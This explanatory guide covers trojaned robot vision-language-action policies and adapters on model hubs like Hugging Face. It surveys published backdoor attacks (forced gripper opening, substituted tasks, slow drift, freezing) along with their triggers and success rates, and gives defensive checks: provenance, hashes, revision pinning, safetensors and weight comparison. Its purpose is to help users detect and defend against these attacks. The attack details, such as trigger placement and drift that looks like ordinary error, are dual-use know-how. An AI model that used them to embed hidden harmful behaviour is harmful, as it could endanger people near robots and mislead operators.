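# Trojaned robot policies and adapters on model hubs: how to vet a downloaded checkpoint

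## Robot policies, adapters and how a trojaned copy reaches a user

A robot policy is a model that turns camera images, the robot's state and usually a written instruction into robot actions. Since 2024, universities and companies have published several such policies as open weights, so anyone can download one, run it on their own robot arm and train it further. People upload many of the resulting models to model hubs, public sites such as Hugging Face where anyone can share and download models. An uploader can offer a modified copy of a well-known policy and describe it as an improvement.

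Such a copy may carry a trojan (many papers say "backdoor"), a hidden behaviour in the weights that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger can be an object on the table, a patch in the image, a phrase in the instruction or a particular state of the robot. The arm works normally until the trigger is present, when it may miss a grasp, drop what it is holding or swing towards a person.

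### What a user downloads

A checkpoint holds the saved weights of a whole model and the configuration needed to load them. An adapter is a much smaller file of weight changes that works only when added to the base model it was trained for. Both normally come with a model card, a page where the uploader describes them.

The official OpenVLA card is typical. It lists the developers, the base model, the robot dataset and the licence, and includes a few lines of loading code that turn on an option allowing the loader to run Python files from the repository. According to the card, the model outputs normalized numbers, which the user must convert into real movements using statistics for the specific robot and dataset. Those statistics contain no weights, but they scale every movement, so widening their ranges turns the same network output into a longer move.

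Robot adapters often include more than an adapter file. The OpenVLA Efficiency Project's *OpenVLA-7B LoRA+OFT for LIBERO-10* is an adapter-only release, so the user downloads the seven-billion-parameter base model separately. The repository contains the adapter file, a separate action head (the part of the network that outputs movements), a projector that feeds in the robot's joint and gripper readings, a file of normalization statistics, and the settings for processing text and images. According to the model card, an ordinary adapter loader cannot rebuild the policy from these files. Anyone who inspects only the adapter file therefore misses two trained parts of the network, the action head and the projector.

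Some uploaders merge the adapter into the base weights before publishing. The repository *openvla oft dexverse* has a merged checkpoint and keeps the original adapter in a folder "for provenance only"; the serving script never loads it. Another merged model, *pi05 pp9robot bs128 step7999*, is from the pi0 family. According to its card, the weights have the same shapes as those of a full fine-tune and load in the same way. A user cannot tell from the file sizes alone whether a model is merged or fully fine-tuned.

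People have ordinary reasons to download a stranger's copy. Physical Intelligence, the company behind pi0, publishes the base weights and several checkpoints fine-tuned for common robots. But the uploader of *pi0.5 base*, a copy of a later model in the family, writes that the official files exist only in the format of JAX, a numerical library, and offers a conversion to PyTorch, another such library. The uploader says the conversion changed no weights, and adds two statistics files that the official release lacks. Making an adapter is also routine, and Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* explains how to train one and name its repository on the hub. Uploaders' descriptions of their adapters vary a lot. *Franka Pico4 Pi0 Models* contains five folders of pi0 adapters, each with five successive checkpoints, and the hub displays a warning that the card's metadata is missing or empty. None of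 these uploads is under any suspicion, but because honest releases can look very different from official ones, a dishonest release is harder to recognize by its appearance.

### How OpenVLA, Octo and pi0 produce actions

The three model families that come up most often differ in how they turn the network's internal state into a movement, which is the last step. That step determines which attacks work on a model and which checks make sense for it.

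*OpenVLA* (Kim, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024) presents a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that starts from a pretrained vision-language model. Two image encoders turn the camera picture into patch features, a small projector maps those into the input space of the language model Llama 2, and the language model then writes out the action one token at a time, as it would text. An action has seven numbers: three for the change in position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. For each number, the developers divided the range between the 1st and 99th percentiles of the training data into 256 equal bins and assigned each bin a token in the language model's vocabulary. If that range were 51.2 millimetres wide for some axis, one bin would cover 0.2 millimetres.

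The label "based on OpenVLA" on a model card doesn't specify the action format, because some models derived from OpenVLA don't choose actions from a fixed set of tokens. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) describes one such variant, OpenVLA-OFT, which replaces the language model's output layer with a four-layer network that produces continuous numbers. The LIBERO-10 adapter described above is of this type, which is why it has a separate action head.

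Octo is far smaller, with released checkpoints of 27 million and 93 million parameters (Ghosh, Walke and colleagues, 2024). A transformer processes the instruction and images once. A lightweight diffusion head then generates a chunk of several consecutive actions by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps, guided by the transformer's summary of the scene. Ghosh and colleagues recommend updating the full model during fine-tuning because this worked better than freezing parts of it, so a model published after following their recipe will be a whole new checkpoint. The design also lets users add new cameras or action heads without changing the pretrained transformer, so a legitimate Octo derivative may contain parts that the original lacks.

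π0 generates actions by flow matching, a relative of diffusion. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) built it by adding an "action expert" to an open vision-language model of 3 billion parameters. The expert is a second set of weights, with 300 million parameters, that handles the robot's state and actions. During training, they blended recorded action chunks with random noise in varying proportions, and the network learned the direction from the noise to the recorded actions. At run time, the policy starts from pure noise. At each step the network computes a direction and the policy moves a tenth of the way, so ten steps produce a chunk of 50 future actions. These actions are smooth enough to control a robot at up to 50 commands a second. An error in the direction at an early step carries through to the later steps.

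*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that attacks designed for token outputs do not transfer directly to flow-matching models, and presents an attack made for those models. Similarly, validating a defensive check on OpenVLA's tokens does not show that it works on pi0.

### What a LoRA adapter contains

Most of the adapters in question use low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced for language models. A neural network consists largely of weight matrices. Full fine-tuning changes every number in them. LoRA leaves an original matrix W₀ as it is and learns an update ΔW of a restricted form, the product of two thin matrices B and A:

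W = W₀ + ΔW, with ΔW = (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that sets the strength of the update. The LIBERO-10 adapter has a rank of 32 and an α of 16, so under this formula the loader multiplies BA by one half before adding it to W₀. Changing α in the configuration file changes the robot policy even if A and B stay the same, which is one reason to consider that file part of the model, along with the weights.

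A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix holds 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 32, B and A hold 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 numbers each, or 262,144 together, which is about 1.6% of the full matrix. The proportion is similar for a whole robot policy. Kim and colleagues applied rank-32 LoRA to all the linear layers of a slightly smaller version of OpenVLA and trained 97.6 million parameters out of 7,188.1 million, or 1.4%. At two bytes per number, the adapter would take up about 195 megabytes and the full model about 14.4 gigabytes.

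On a set of tabletop tasks with a Franka arm, the LoRA version succeeded in 68.2% of trials and the fully fine-tuned version in 69.7%. With 33 trials per method and standard errors above seven points, the experiment could not have detected a modest difference, but it shows clearly enough that a 1.4% update can give a policy new skills. There is no obvious reason why an update of that size could not also add a hidden skill.

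The low rank also helps defenders. When an uploader merges an adapter, the published matrix is the full-size W₀ + ΔW. A defender can subtract W₀ to recover ΔW, apart from rounding, but needs exactly the same base model to do so. If the model card correctly describes the adapter as rank 32, the difference will have a rank of at most 32.

### Clean success and attack success

Researchers describe a trojaned policy with two rates, both of which are high for a dangerous trojan. The clean success rate is the share of trigger-free trials in which the robot completes its task. The attack success rate (ASR) is how often the trigger has the attacker's intended effect.

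*TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on defences, reports tests of OpenVLA models carrying a published trojan called BadVLA on four suites of simulated tasks. Without the trigger, the models completed between 94.0% and 98.6% of their tasks, depending on the suite. With the trigger in view, they completed none, and the attack success rate (ASR) was 100% on every suite.

That ASR counts any failure of the task. The published values fit a simple formula, the share of the clean success that the trigger destroys:

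ASR = (clean success − success with trigger) / clean success

A policy that succeeds in 90% of clean trials and 45% of triggered ones would have an ASR of 50% by this measure, whether the arm froze, missed the cup or struck the table in the failed trials. Other papers count only the trials in which the robot does what the attacker chose. That standard is stricter, so the two kinds of figure are not comparable.

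Dividing by the clean rate matters because robot policies often fail without any attack. Kim and colleagues report that OpenVLA's typical success rate on their tasks is below 90%, and the clean LoRA version above failed in almost a third of its trials. If someone had placed a harmless mug in the scene and counted every failure as a successful attack, that clean policy would have had an "ASR" of about 32%. These ordinary failures also help an attacker, because an operator who sees one odd failure on a real robot has little reason to suspect a trojan.

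### What the attacker controls and what the user holds

Three different dangers can arrive with a robot model, and they call for different precautions.

Malicious code in the files runs when the user loads the model and attacks the computer, regardless of the quality of the weights. A file scanner may catch the code, and a weight format that cannot hold executable code prevents this attack, but weights in that format can carry a trojan as easily as weights in any other.

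Poisoned demonstrations affect users who train their own policies. Demonstrations are recorded examples of a robot doing a task, and an attacker can slip altered ones into a public dataset. These users have the data, so they can at least inspect it and drop suspicious episodes or retrain without them.

A user who downloads weights that already contain a trojan has none of those options, because the training happened elsewhere and the user never sees the data. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this weight poisoning, as distinct from data poisoning, and notes that poisoned data can produce poisoned weights. So the publisher of a trojaned checkpoint may also be a victim. A reputable laboratory can unknowingly fine-tune on a contaminated dataset and release the trojan under its own name.

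The most important case for a hub is a deliberate attack, in which the attacker takes an open model, controls all of its further training, and writes the model card. The user has the weights and configuration but knows only what the card claims about the training. An and colleagues assume this route in *FlowHijack*. The adversary fine-tunes a public base model such as pi0 or OpenVLA with a small amount of poisoned data, then releases it "disguised as a high-performance variant" for developers to pick up. In work on language-model adapters, Chen and colleagues showed with six adapters that an attacker can also alter someone else's published adapter and have it ready to republish without its original training data.

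The promise of better performance is good bait partly because it can be true. Fine-tuning on a task usually raises success on that task, and a trojan need not spoil the gain. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the BadVLA models were excellent policies until the trigger appeared. A user may therefore repeat the advertised benchmark and get the advertised number without detecting the trojan.

Fu and colleagues assume a user who runs a frozen open checkpoint and can read its internal activations, alter the camera image before each query and record a small number of clean episodes in their own workspace. This user has no poisoned data or example of the trigger, and does not know where in the image it would appear. On a hub, the user can often also compare the copy with the official base model, which the attacker cannot change. The attacker, meanwhile, needs the trigger to appear in front of a robot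 they may never see. Either someone places it there, or the attacker chooses something that occurs by itself, such as the upside-down cup and open drawer that An and colleagues use.

A limited search found no public report of a trojaned robot policy on a model hub. *How Robot AI Model Poisoning Turns Firmware Supply Chain Attacks Into Physical Safety Risks*, an article by the security vendor VicOne, reports no case either. The real incident it describes, from March 2026, involved compromised software packages that stole credentials, and its example of a warehouse robot that ignores obstacles near a yellow floor marker is hypothetical. The lack of reports is only modest evidence that such attacks are rare outside the laboratory, because a trojan causes no incident until its trigger appears, and operators may have logged an activated one as a failed grasp.

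## What a trojaned policy makes the robot do

How soon an operator notices a trojan depends on what the arm does when the trigger appears. The published attacks produce five kinds of behaviour, most of which resemble ordinary robot faults. The last column of this table is based on judgement rather than measurement.

| Behaviour | What an observer sees | Ordinary fault it resembles |
|---|---|---|
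| General task failure | The arm misses, drops the object or wanders off | Almost any failure of a weak policy |
| One forced action | The gripper opens while carrying something | A slipped grasp |
| Substituted task | The arm competently does a different job | A misread instruction |
| Slow drift | A smooth approach ends a few centimetres to one side | Poor calibration |
| Freezing | The arm goes to one pose and stays there | A crash or lost connection |

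Most of the simulated results come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm does household tasks on a tabletop. It has four suites of ten tasks each: Spatial, Object, Goal and Long (also called LIBERO-10), which has longer tasks.

### General task failure

BadVLA, the trojan in the defence tests described above, makes the robot fail without steering it towards anything in particular, so the arm may fail differently each time. Failures that all happen with the same mug on the table would be a clue, but only if someone recorded what was on the table.

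In *State Backdoor*, Guo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) caused the same kind of failure using the arm's starting pose as the trigger. They worked with the SO-101, a cheap 3D-printable arm. In their example images, the triggered robot fails to put a block in a cup and barely moves a tennis ball that it should push. They tested five policies, including OpenVLA and π0, on five real tasks, with 100 trials per task. The trojaned policies completed 78.6% to 97.1% of tasks from the normal pose, depending on the policy and task. From the trigger pose, the reported ASR was 89.5% to 98.3%, with any task failure counted as a successful attack.

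These figures are very high for a real arm, and they are hard to interpret. Guo and colleagues leave the ASR blank for clean policies, so we can't tell how often an ordinary policy fails from the altered pose. It is also unclear how many trials each figure represents, because a hundred pass-or-fail trials would give whole percentages and nearly all the figures have decimals.

In one of the stranger simulated results, ACT, a small policy without a language model, completed 48.3% of the long tasks from the normal pose, so it failed 51.7%. Its attack success rate (ASR) on the same suite was 45.7%. If ASR is the share of triggered trials that failed, the robot failed slightly less often with the trigger than without it.

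A separate test gives better evidence that the response is specific to the pose. Guo and colleagues ranked a set of candidate poses by how strongly the policy reacted, and the true trigger came first 97.3% of the time on average. It seems that a starting pose can work as a trigger, but the 90% figures are less certain.

### A forced gripper opening

*DropVLA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), first posted as TabVLA, describes a trojan that forces a single action, opening the gripper. The robot picks something up, carries it normally and then lets go. This looks like a slipped grasp, but in a slip the object slides out of closed fingers. If the robot's log contains a command to open the gripper in mid-air, the policy caused the drop, through either a trojan or an ordinary mistake.

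Xu and colleagues tested OpenVLA-7B on LIBERO-Spatial, with 200 trials per evaluation and three training runs per setting. The trigger was a red patch in the image, and an attack counted as successful only if the gripper opened within 0.05 seconds of the patch appearing. The attack success rate (ASR) was between 98.67% and 99.83%, depending on how much of the training data they had poisoned (0.31% to 5% of episodes). Without the trigger, the trojaned policies kept at least 98.5% of the clean policy's success rate. The ASR excludes trials in which the robot never reached the point where the trigger applied, so ordinary failures do not inflate it.

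The attack was much weaker on a real Franka arm, where it succeeded in 20% of 200 trials. Xu and colleagues ran these trials with π0-fast, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens, using three tasks and a blue cube as the trigger. They attribute the lower success rate to the camera's changing viewpoint, which shifts the cube's position in the image as the arm moves. Their account of these trials doesn't include how often the arm dropped objects when the cube was absent, so some of the 20% may be accidental drops.

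*AttackVLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on VLAs, also reports 20% for TabVLA on a Franka arm. The two papers share most of their authors and use the same policy, tasks, trigger and number of trials, so this is probably the same experiment and should count once.

### A substituted task

AttackVLA also introduces BackdoorVLA, an attack that makes the arm carry out a whole sequence of actions the attacker chose. In one pair of example trials, the robot puts a piece of fried chicken in a rubbish bin when there is no trigger, and on a plate when a blue cube is in view. An operator might well blame the wording of the instruction or the model's grasp of language for the wrong placement, but is unlikely to blame the gripper.

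The trigger combined an object with the phrase "\*magic\*", and Li and colleagues counted a trial as a success only if the robot reproduced the chosen sequence. Across the four LIBERO suites, the attack success rate averaged 75.35% on OpenVLA, 51.63% on SpatialVLA (another open VLA) and 48.23% on π0-fast. On OpenVLA, the attack succeeded every time on the Object suite but only 19.2% of the time on LIBERO-10, whose tasks are longer and more varied.

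Li and colleagues trained two trojaned copies of π0-fast, each with its own target sequence, and ran 200 trials on the Franka arm. The robot performed the attacker's sequence 50% of the time on average. Without the trigger, it completed 60% of its ordinary tasks, so the trojan was almost as reliable as the policy's normal work. If a policy often fails at a task, such as putting chicken on a plate, it will also often fail when an attacker triggers that task.

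GoBA, a goal-oriented attack published in 2025, uses a physical object to redirect the robot. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) re-ran it on four policies with 1% of the demonstrations poisoned, using 500 triggered trials per setting. With OpenVLA-OFT on the Goal suite, GoBA made the robot fail its instructed task in 94.2% of trials but complete the attacker's task in only 35.6%. Averaged over the four suites, the completion rate for the attacker's task ranged from 7.7% to 17.2%, depending on the policy. These results may understate what GoBA can do, because they come from researchers who were presenting a rival attack and deliberately kept the level of poisoning low.

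With OpenVLA-OFT on the Spatial suite, GoBA nearly always sent the arm to the attacker's object, but the share of trials still on course to complete the attack fell by 49.8 percentage points between lifting the object and releasing it. In those failed trials, an observer would see the arm pick up the wrong object and not finish the task, which looks more like an ordinary error than sabotage.

Huang and colleagues' own attack completed the attacker's task in 78.2% of simulated trials on average. They also tested it on an AgileX PiPER arm running π0.5, with four tasks and 20 triggered trials for each. The trigger was a blue cup on the table, which the trojan was supposed to make the arm put on a white plate regardless of its instructions. The arm did so in 46 of 80 trials (57.5%) and failed its instructed task in 72 (90%), so in 26 trials it achieved neither goal. Without the cup, the trojaned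 policy completed its instructed task in 48 of 80 trials, compared with 50 of 80 for a clean policy.

With 80 trials, the 95% confidence interval around 57.5% is roughly 47% to 68%. Huang and colleagues do not report how the clean policy behaved on the real arm with the cup present. That matters less than usual here because, although a clean policy might often fail a task because of the cup, it would rarely pick up the cup and set it on the plate.

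### A slow drift

SilentDrift makes the gripper veer gradually off course. Xu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *SILENT DRIFT*, a separate group from the DropVLA authors, exploit the fact that many policies output a chunk of K movements at once. The robot carries out the chunk without using new camera images, and each movement is a change from the current position. If a trojan adds a small error δᵢ to each movement, the errors add up over the chunk:

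E = δ₀ + δ₁ + … + δ_(K−1)

An error of 1 millimetre in the same direction, repeated over 50 movements, puts the gripper 5 centimetres off. A policy that used a new image after every movement could correct most of this error. In tests, the attack became much more effective when the chunk of movements planned from each image grew from one to four.

Xu and colleagues report an average ASR in LIBERO of 92.7% for π0 and 93.2% for VLA-Adapter, a model with half a billion parameters, using the formula given earlier, which counts any failure. Clean success stayed above 92% for both. The trigger did not have to be visible for long, since it worked about as well when it appeared with the gripper 15 centimetres from the object as when it appeared much earlier. At 5 centimetres the attack was weak because too little of the movement remained for the drift to build up.

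Of the five behaviours, this one is probably the easiest to mistake for an ordinary error. The arm moves at a normal speed, approaches the right object and closes its gripper beside it. A shifted camera or a badly calibrated joint can produce the same near miss, although a calibration error would remain without the trigger. Xu and colleagues claim that human evaluators cannot see the drift, and support this with example frames and plotted paths. They report results only from simulation. A real arm has its own position errors, which could hide the drift from an operator or interfere with it.

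### A frozen arm

Bühler and Schutera (2026), in *!Imperio, smolVLA*, studied a trojan that locks the arm in one position. Their policy, smolVLA, is a small VLA for inexpensive robots, and it had to place a Lego brick on a black square with an SO-101 arm. The trigger was the word "!Imperio" anywhere in the instruction. They evaluated three models in 120 real trials each, 30 without the trigger word and 90 with it.

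The model with three poisoned episodes in its training data completed none of its 90 trials with the trigger word. The arm went to a fixed joint position instead of attempting the task. Without the trigger word, all three models succeeded about half the time.

Adding "!Imperio" to the instructions of the model with no poisoned data reduced its success from about 50% to 27.8%, only because the word was unfamiliar. By the formula used for BadVLA and SilentDrift, this clean model has an ASR of about 44%. Anyone who tests a downloaded policy with strange words will see similar failures, and needs the base model's results on the same words for comparison.

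With only one poisoned episode, the triggered robot succeeded in 6.7% of trials. It kept moving plausibly but missed, rather than freezing. A weakly learned trojan can therefore look like general task failure even if the attacker intended something more specific.

People will notice a frozen arm, but they may well blame a software crash and restart the robot. The log can also help distinguish the two, because a crashed policy sends no commands, while a policy with this trojan keeps sending commands for the same joint position.

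### What can serve as a trigger

Different triggers can cause the same behaviour, so it helps to classify triggers and behaviours separately. The studies used image patches, everyday objects, phrases and the robot's starting pose as triggers.

**Patches.** In the DropVLA simulations, the trigger was a red circle in the top-left corner of the camera image. Xu and colleagues found that its appearance hardly mattered. One trojaned policy still responded in 99.5% of trials when the patch was a triangle, twice as large or mostly transparent. Position mattered far more, with the rate falling to 85.5% in the bottom-right corner and 0.5% in the centre. A reviewer who tests the right patch in the wrong place could therefore see the robot behave normally. On a real robot, keeping a mark in one corner of the image would require something like a sticker on the lens or access to the video feed.

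Researchers can design patches that mislead clean models, so a policy that misbehaves when a patch is in view does not necessarily have a trojan. Li and colleagues printed a patch that made an untampered π0-fast fail 42.5% of its trials on the Franka arm.

**Everyday objects.** An everyday object is easier to bring into a workspace than a patch, and people are less likely to question it. Li and colleagues tried a cup, a wine bottle and a popcorn container as triggers for OpenVLA on LIBERO-Object, and each produced the attacker's sequence in at least 98.9% of trials.

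A trigger phrase can be an odd string such as "!Imperio" or an ordinary word such as "carefully". In the DropVLA tests, "carefully" worked when Xu and colleagues added it to the end of an instruction. An operator could easily type that word by chance, but if no one does, the attacker needs some way to influence the instructions.

A pose trigger is the arm's starting position, so nothing on the table or in the instruction looks unusual. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who leaves the arm in a slightly different position after calibrating it. The robot's joint-angle record would show the change, but people rarely have a reason to look at it.

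Guo and colleagues argue that pose triggers suit real robots better than visible ones because lighting, background and viewpoint alter how an object looks to the camera. In support, they re-ran two attacks with visible triggers on their SO-101 arm. BadVLA caused failure in 54.4% to 76.2% of trials, depending on the policy and task. TrojanRobot, a 2024 attack that they describe as adding a separate malicious component to the policy, caused failure in 35.8% to 71.2%. Their own attack had a higher failure rate than either on every policy and task. As with GoBA, though, the results for BadVLA and TrojanRobot come from competitors.

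### Visual triggers and text triggers

The evidence on whether visual or text triggers work better is mixed. The strongest evidence for visual triggers comes from DropVLA. When 5% of the training episodes carried the trojan, both kinds of trigger worked almost every time. At 0.31%, the visual trigger still had an attack success rate of 98.67%, while the text trigger averaged 31.17% with a standard deviation of 53 points across three training runs. A spread that wide means one run learned the trigger almost completely and the other two hardly learned it.

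The visual trigger also carried over to new tasks better than the phrase did. Xu and colleagues trained policies on LIBERO-Spatial and tested them on LIBERO-Goal without further training. The patch opened the gripper in 96.27% of 134 valid trials, and the phrase did so in one of 138 (0.72%). They suggest this is because the patch looks the same in every task, while the wording of instructions changes from one suite to another. In a policy trained with both triggers, removing the patch reduced the attack success rate (ASR) from 100% to 1%, while removing the phrase made no difference.

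Li and colleagues found the opposite. When they gave BackdoorVLA only one kind of trigger, text averaged 66.68% and images 46.21%. Text scored higher for all three policies on all four suites. Using both gave 58.4%, which they attribute to interference between the two during learning. Text also did slightly better in their simulated re-run of the gripper attack, at 94.92% against 88.25%.

The amount of poisoned data probably explains much of the disagreement. Li and colleagues poisoned 4% of the demonstrations, close to the level at which text worked perfectly in the DropVLA tests. A policy may need more examples to learn words reliably. Bühler and Schutera needed only about 1%, but they used one task and a very unusual word.

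The low-data results are little reassurance about a downloaded checkpoint, because an attacker who does all the training can use as many poisoned examples as they like. The failure of text triggers to carry over to new tasks is a more serious obstacle for the attacker, who does not know which tasks a stranger will give the robot or how they will word them. This gives a reviewer some reason to check for visual triggers first, though text triggers are still worth checking.

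### How much the physical trials show

Five of the papers report trials on real arms. Their success criteria differ, so the percentages in the table do not form a ranking.

| Study | Arm and policy | Trigger | Trials | Result with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues (DropVLA) | Franka, π0-fast | Blue cube | 200 | Forced gripper opening in 20% |
| Li and colleagues (BackdoorVLA) | Franka, π0-fast | Blue cube and phrase | 200 | Attacker's sequence in 50% |
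| Huang and colleagues | PiPER, π0.5 | Blue cup | 80 | Attacker's task in 57.5%, instructed task failed in 90% |
| Guo and colleagues | SO-101, five policies | Starting pose | 100 per task | Any failure in 89.5% to 98.3% |
| Bühler and Schutera | SO-101, smolVLA | Word | 90 | No task completed (model with three poisoned episodes) |

These trials show that trojans can work outside a simulator, but they are a weak basis for estimating how often they would. They cover three models of robot arm and a small set of tabletop tasks, mostly picking up and placing things. Only Guo and colleagues' study tested OpenVLA on a real arm, and none of the five studies tested Octo.

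Simulated attack success rates don't consistently predict physical ones, so a reviewer can't apply a standard discount to them. The gripper attack succeeded about 99% of the time on OpenVLA in simulation, but 20% of the time on π0-fast on the Franka. BackdoorVLA's rate on π0-fast stayed about the same, at 48% and 50%. Huang and colleagues' attack on π0.5 fell from 80% to 57.5%, while State Backdoor's rates were higher on the real arm than in simulation.

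The researchers also chose triggers that suited their own set-ups. Xu and colleagues put the blue cube in the same place during training and testing, and Bühler and Schutera tested in the room where they had recorded their data. The uploader of a trojaned checkpoint would usually know much less about the victim's arm, cameras and table. None of the five studies trained a trojan in one laboratory and tested it on another laboratory's robot, which is the situation a hub user faces.

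## Checking the publisher, the lineage and the files

Before loading a downloaded policy, a user can check where it came from and what its files contain. These checks don't need a robot:

1. Does the account belong to the person or organization it appears to?
2. Which base model, and which revision of it, does the copy derive from?
3. Do the files that should be unchanged match the originals?
4. Has the user fixed the exact revision to download?
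5. Can any of the files run code when loaded?

A downloaded checkpoint can pass all five checks and still contain a trojan. The checks are still worth doing because they stop several simpler attacks and because any later comparison of the weights requires the right base model.

### The account and its name

Anyone can put "OpenVLA" in the title of an upload, so the account name before the slash is the part of the address to check. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026), an article on a German AI website, advises readers to follow a link from the developer's own site or documentation rather than search for a model by name. This protects against imitations. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a fake OpenAI repository that copied the real model card almost word for word.

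A plausible account name is weak evidence of who published a checkpoint. *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a case record, describes how a researcher registered an unverified organization in a company's name, and the company's own employees found it and joined. Checking the name also reveals almost nothing about an anonymous account, which passes automatically because it doesn't claim to be anyone in particular. A cryptographic signature would prove who published the files, but not what the weights do.

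Even a genuine account name can pass to someone else. *Model Namespace Reuse* (Saraf and Balassiano, 2025), a report from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, found that when a Hugging Face account is deleted, anyone can register its name. Suppose a start-up publishes a grasping policy as ArmLab/grasp and later deletes its account. Scripts that load ArmLab/grasp stop working. If a stranger then registers "ArmLab" and uploads a different model called "grasp", the scripts work again but load the stranger's model.

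A company takeover can make the change harder to notice. If ArmLab transfers its models to a new owner before deleting the account, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old name to the new one, and users' scripts keep running. If a stranger then registers the old name and recreates the model there, the redirect stops and the scripts load the stranger's model without interruption.

Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two commercial platforms. Google's Vertex AI still listed models as verified for deployment after their authors deleted their accounts. The researchers registered one of the abandoned names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and gained access to the container that ran it. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found thousands of open-source projects that referred to models whose names anyone could claim. Google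 has since started scanning daily for orphaned models, but in September 2025 the researchers still considered the underlying problem unsolved.

Robot adapters have an extra weakness because their configuration usually identifies the base model by account and name. If someone else takes over that name, a user could load a carefully vetted adapter onto a stranger's base weights.

### The base model and the files that should match

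The uploader writes the model card, including the line that names the base model. "Based on pi0" could mean the base weights or any of the fine-tuned checkpoints that Physical Intelligence has published. A defender can recover the uploader's weight update by subtracting the starting weights from the downloaded ones, but subtracting the wrong revision mixes the developer's own changes with the uploader's.

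Users can check whether a copy's files are unchanged by comparing their SHA-256 hashes, short fingerprints computed from each file's contents, with those of the official files, which the copy's uploader can't alter. Identical files have the same hash, and in practice nobody can make a different file with a matching one. How much should match depends on the kind of release, and the entries below are rules of thumb.

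| Release | Should normally match the official files | Will normally differ |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter | The whole base model, downloaded from the official account | The adapter, plus any action head, projector or statistics supplied with it |
| Full fine-tune or merged checkpoint | Tokenizer, image-processing settings, Python model code | Weight files, often the normalization statistics |
| Format conversion | The numbers inside the weight files, apart from rounding | The hashes of the weight files |

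Changing even one number in a weight file changes its hash, so for a fine-tuned model the user has to compare the matrices with the base model's one by one. If the uploader states on the model card that the image encoder was frozen, the encoder's matrices should equal the base model's. A difference larger than rounding error would contradict the card.

The same kind of comparison can test an uploader's other claims. The uploader of the converted pi0.5 weights says the conversion changed none of them, which anyone can check by converting the official files and comparing the numbers. The DexVerse repository described earlier contains a merged checkpoint and the adapter it was made from. A user can add that adapter to the base model and see whether the result matches the merged checkpoint. If it doesn't, a clean adapter is no evidence about the weights that control the arm, because the robot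 never loads the separate adapter.

Most mismatches will have ordinary explanations, but changed Python files are worth reading line by line, and changed statistics are worth comparing with the robot's real range of movement. As KIberblick points out, a matching hash shows that a file is unchanged, not that it is harmless. If a reputable laboratory has unknowingly trained on poisoned demonstrations, every hash will match even though the checkpoint contains a trojan.

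### Fixing the revision

A model on Hugging Face is stored in a Git repository, which records each change as a commit with its own identifier. Software that loads a model normally fetches the latest version. Saraf and Balassiano recommend naming a specific commit instead, a practice called pinning.

Pinning a commit protects against a later swap because Git computes the commit's identifier from the repository's contents and history. An attacker who takes over an abandoned name can upload new files, but can't practically give them the old identifier, so a request for the pinned commit fails instead of loading the wrong policy. A branch name such as "main" doesn't give this protection, since the owner can point it at different files.

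An adapter user needs to pin both the adapter and its base model. Some configurations also fetch Python code from a third repository, which needs its own pin. For sensitive systems, Saraf and Balassiano advise copying the whole repository to trusted storage after checking it, so the system no longer depends on the hub. That seems a sensible default for a robot that works near people. Pinning keeps out later changes but doesn't remove a trojan already in the pinned commit.

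### Files that can run code

Older model files often use pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the objects, and these instructions can call other functions. Opening a malicious pickle file can therefore run the attacker's program before the model produces any action. Recent versions of PyTorch restrict this by default, but users can turn the restriction off.

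*Malicious ML Model Report* (Ali, 2026) describes a Hugging Face repository presented as LoRA weights. When Ali loaded its two weight files in a controlled environment, they ran shell commands, read sensitive files and contacted outside servers. Hugging Face had flagged the repository as unsafe, but anyone could still download it at the time of the report. heise online's *Hugging Face* describes other models on the site that opened a remote command line for the attacker.

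The safetensors format is designed to avoid this problem. The header gives the name, shape and number type of each matrix, and the rest of the file holds the numbers. The loader copies them into memory without running any instructions from the file. It also rejects the file if the listed matrices don't fill it exactly, so an attacker can't append a program to the end.

The weights can still encode a trojan. One weight might be 0.0132 in a clean policy and 0.0135 in a trojaned one, and neither value is suspicious by itself. The trojan comes from the combined effect of many such values when the trigger appears in the camera image. A malware scanner looks for harmful code, and a weight trojan contains no code, so a clean scan doesn't make one any less likely.

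Scans may not cover the weights. According to KIberblick, Hugging Face's documentation limits its virus scan to files under 2 GB. A 195 MB OpenVLA adapter is below that limit, but a 14.4 GB checkpoint would have to be split into at least eight files to be fully scanned.

A repository can be unsafe even if its weights are stored as safetensors. If a copy of OpenVLA keeps the option to run Python files from the repository, loading it can run whatever the uploader put in those files. The user can read the files first, or load the weights with a trusted copy of the model code.

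The software that runs a policy can also have flaws. In April 2026, NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database, recorded one in LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics software. LeRobot can run a policy on one computer, the policy server, and send the actions to another that controls the robot. In versions up to 0.5.1, both computers unpickle data from the network without checking who sent it, so an attacker who can reach either one over the network can run code on it. The Hacker News (2026) gives the flaw a severity score of 9.3 out of 10.

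Downloading a malicious checkpoint doesn't trigger this flaw, and using a safetensors file doesn't prevent it, because the flaw isn't in how checkpoints are loaded. An attacker can exploit it without publishing a model. PT Security's *Lerobot · Lerobot · CVE-2026-25874* lists every version before 0.6.0 as affected, which suggests but doesn't confirm that 0.6.0 has a fix. Until an operator has confirmed the fix, it is safest to keep the policy server and the robot on an isolated network.

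### The November 2026 scan

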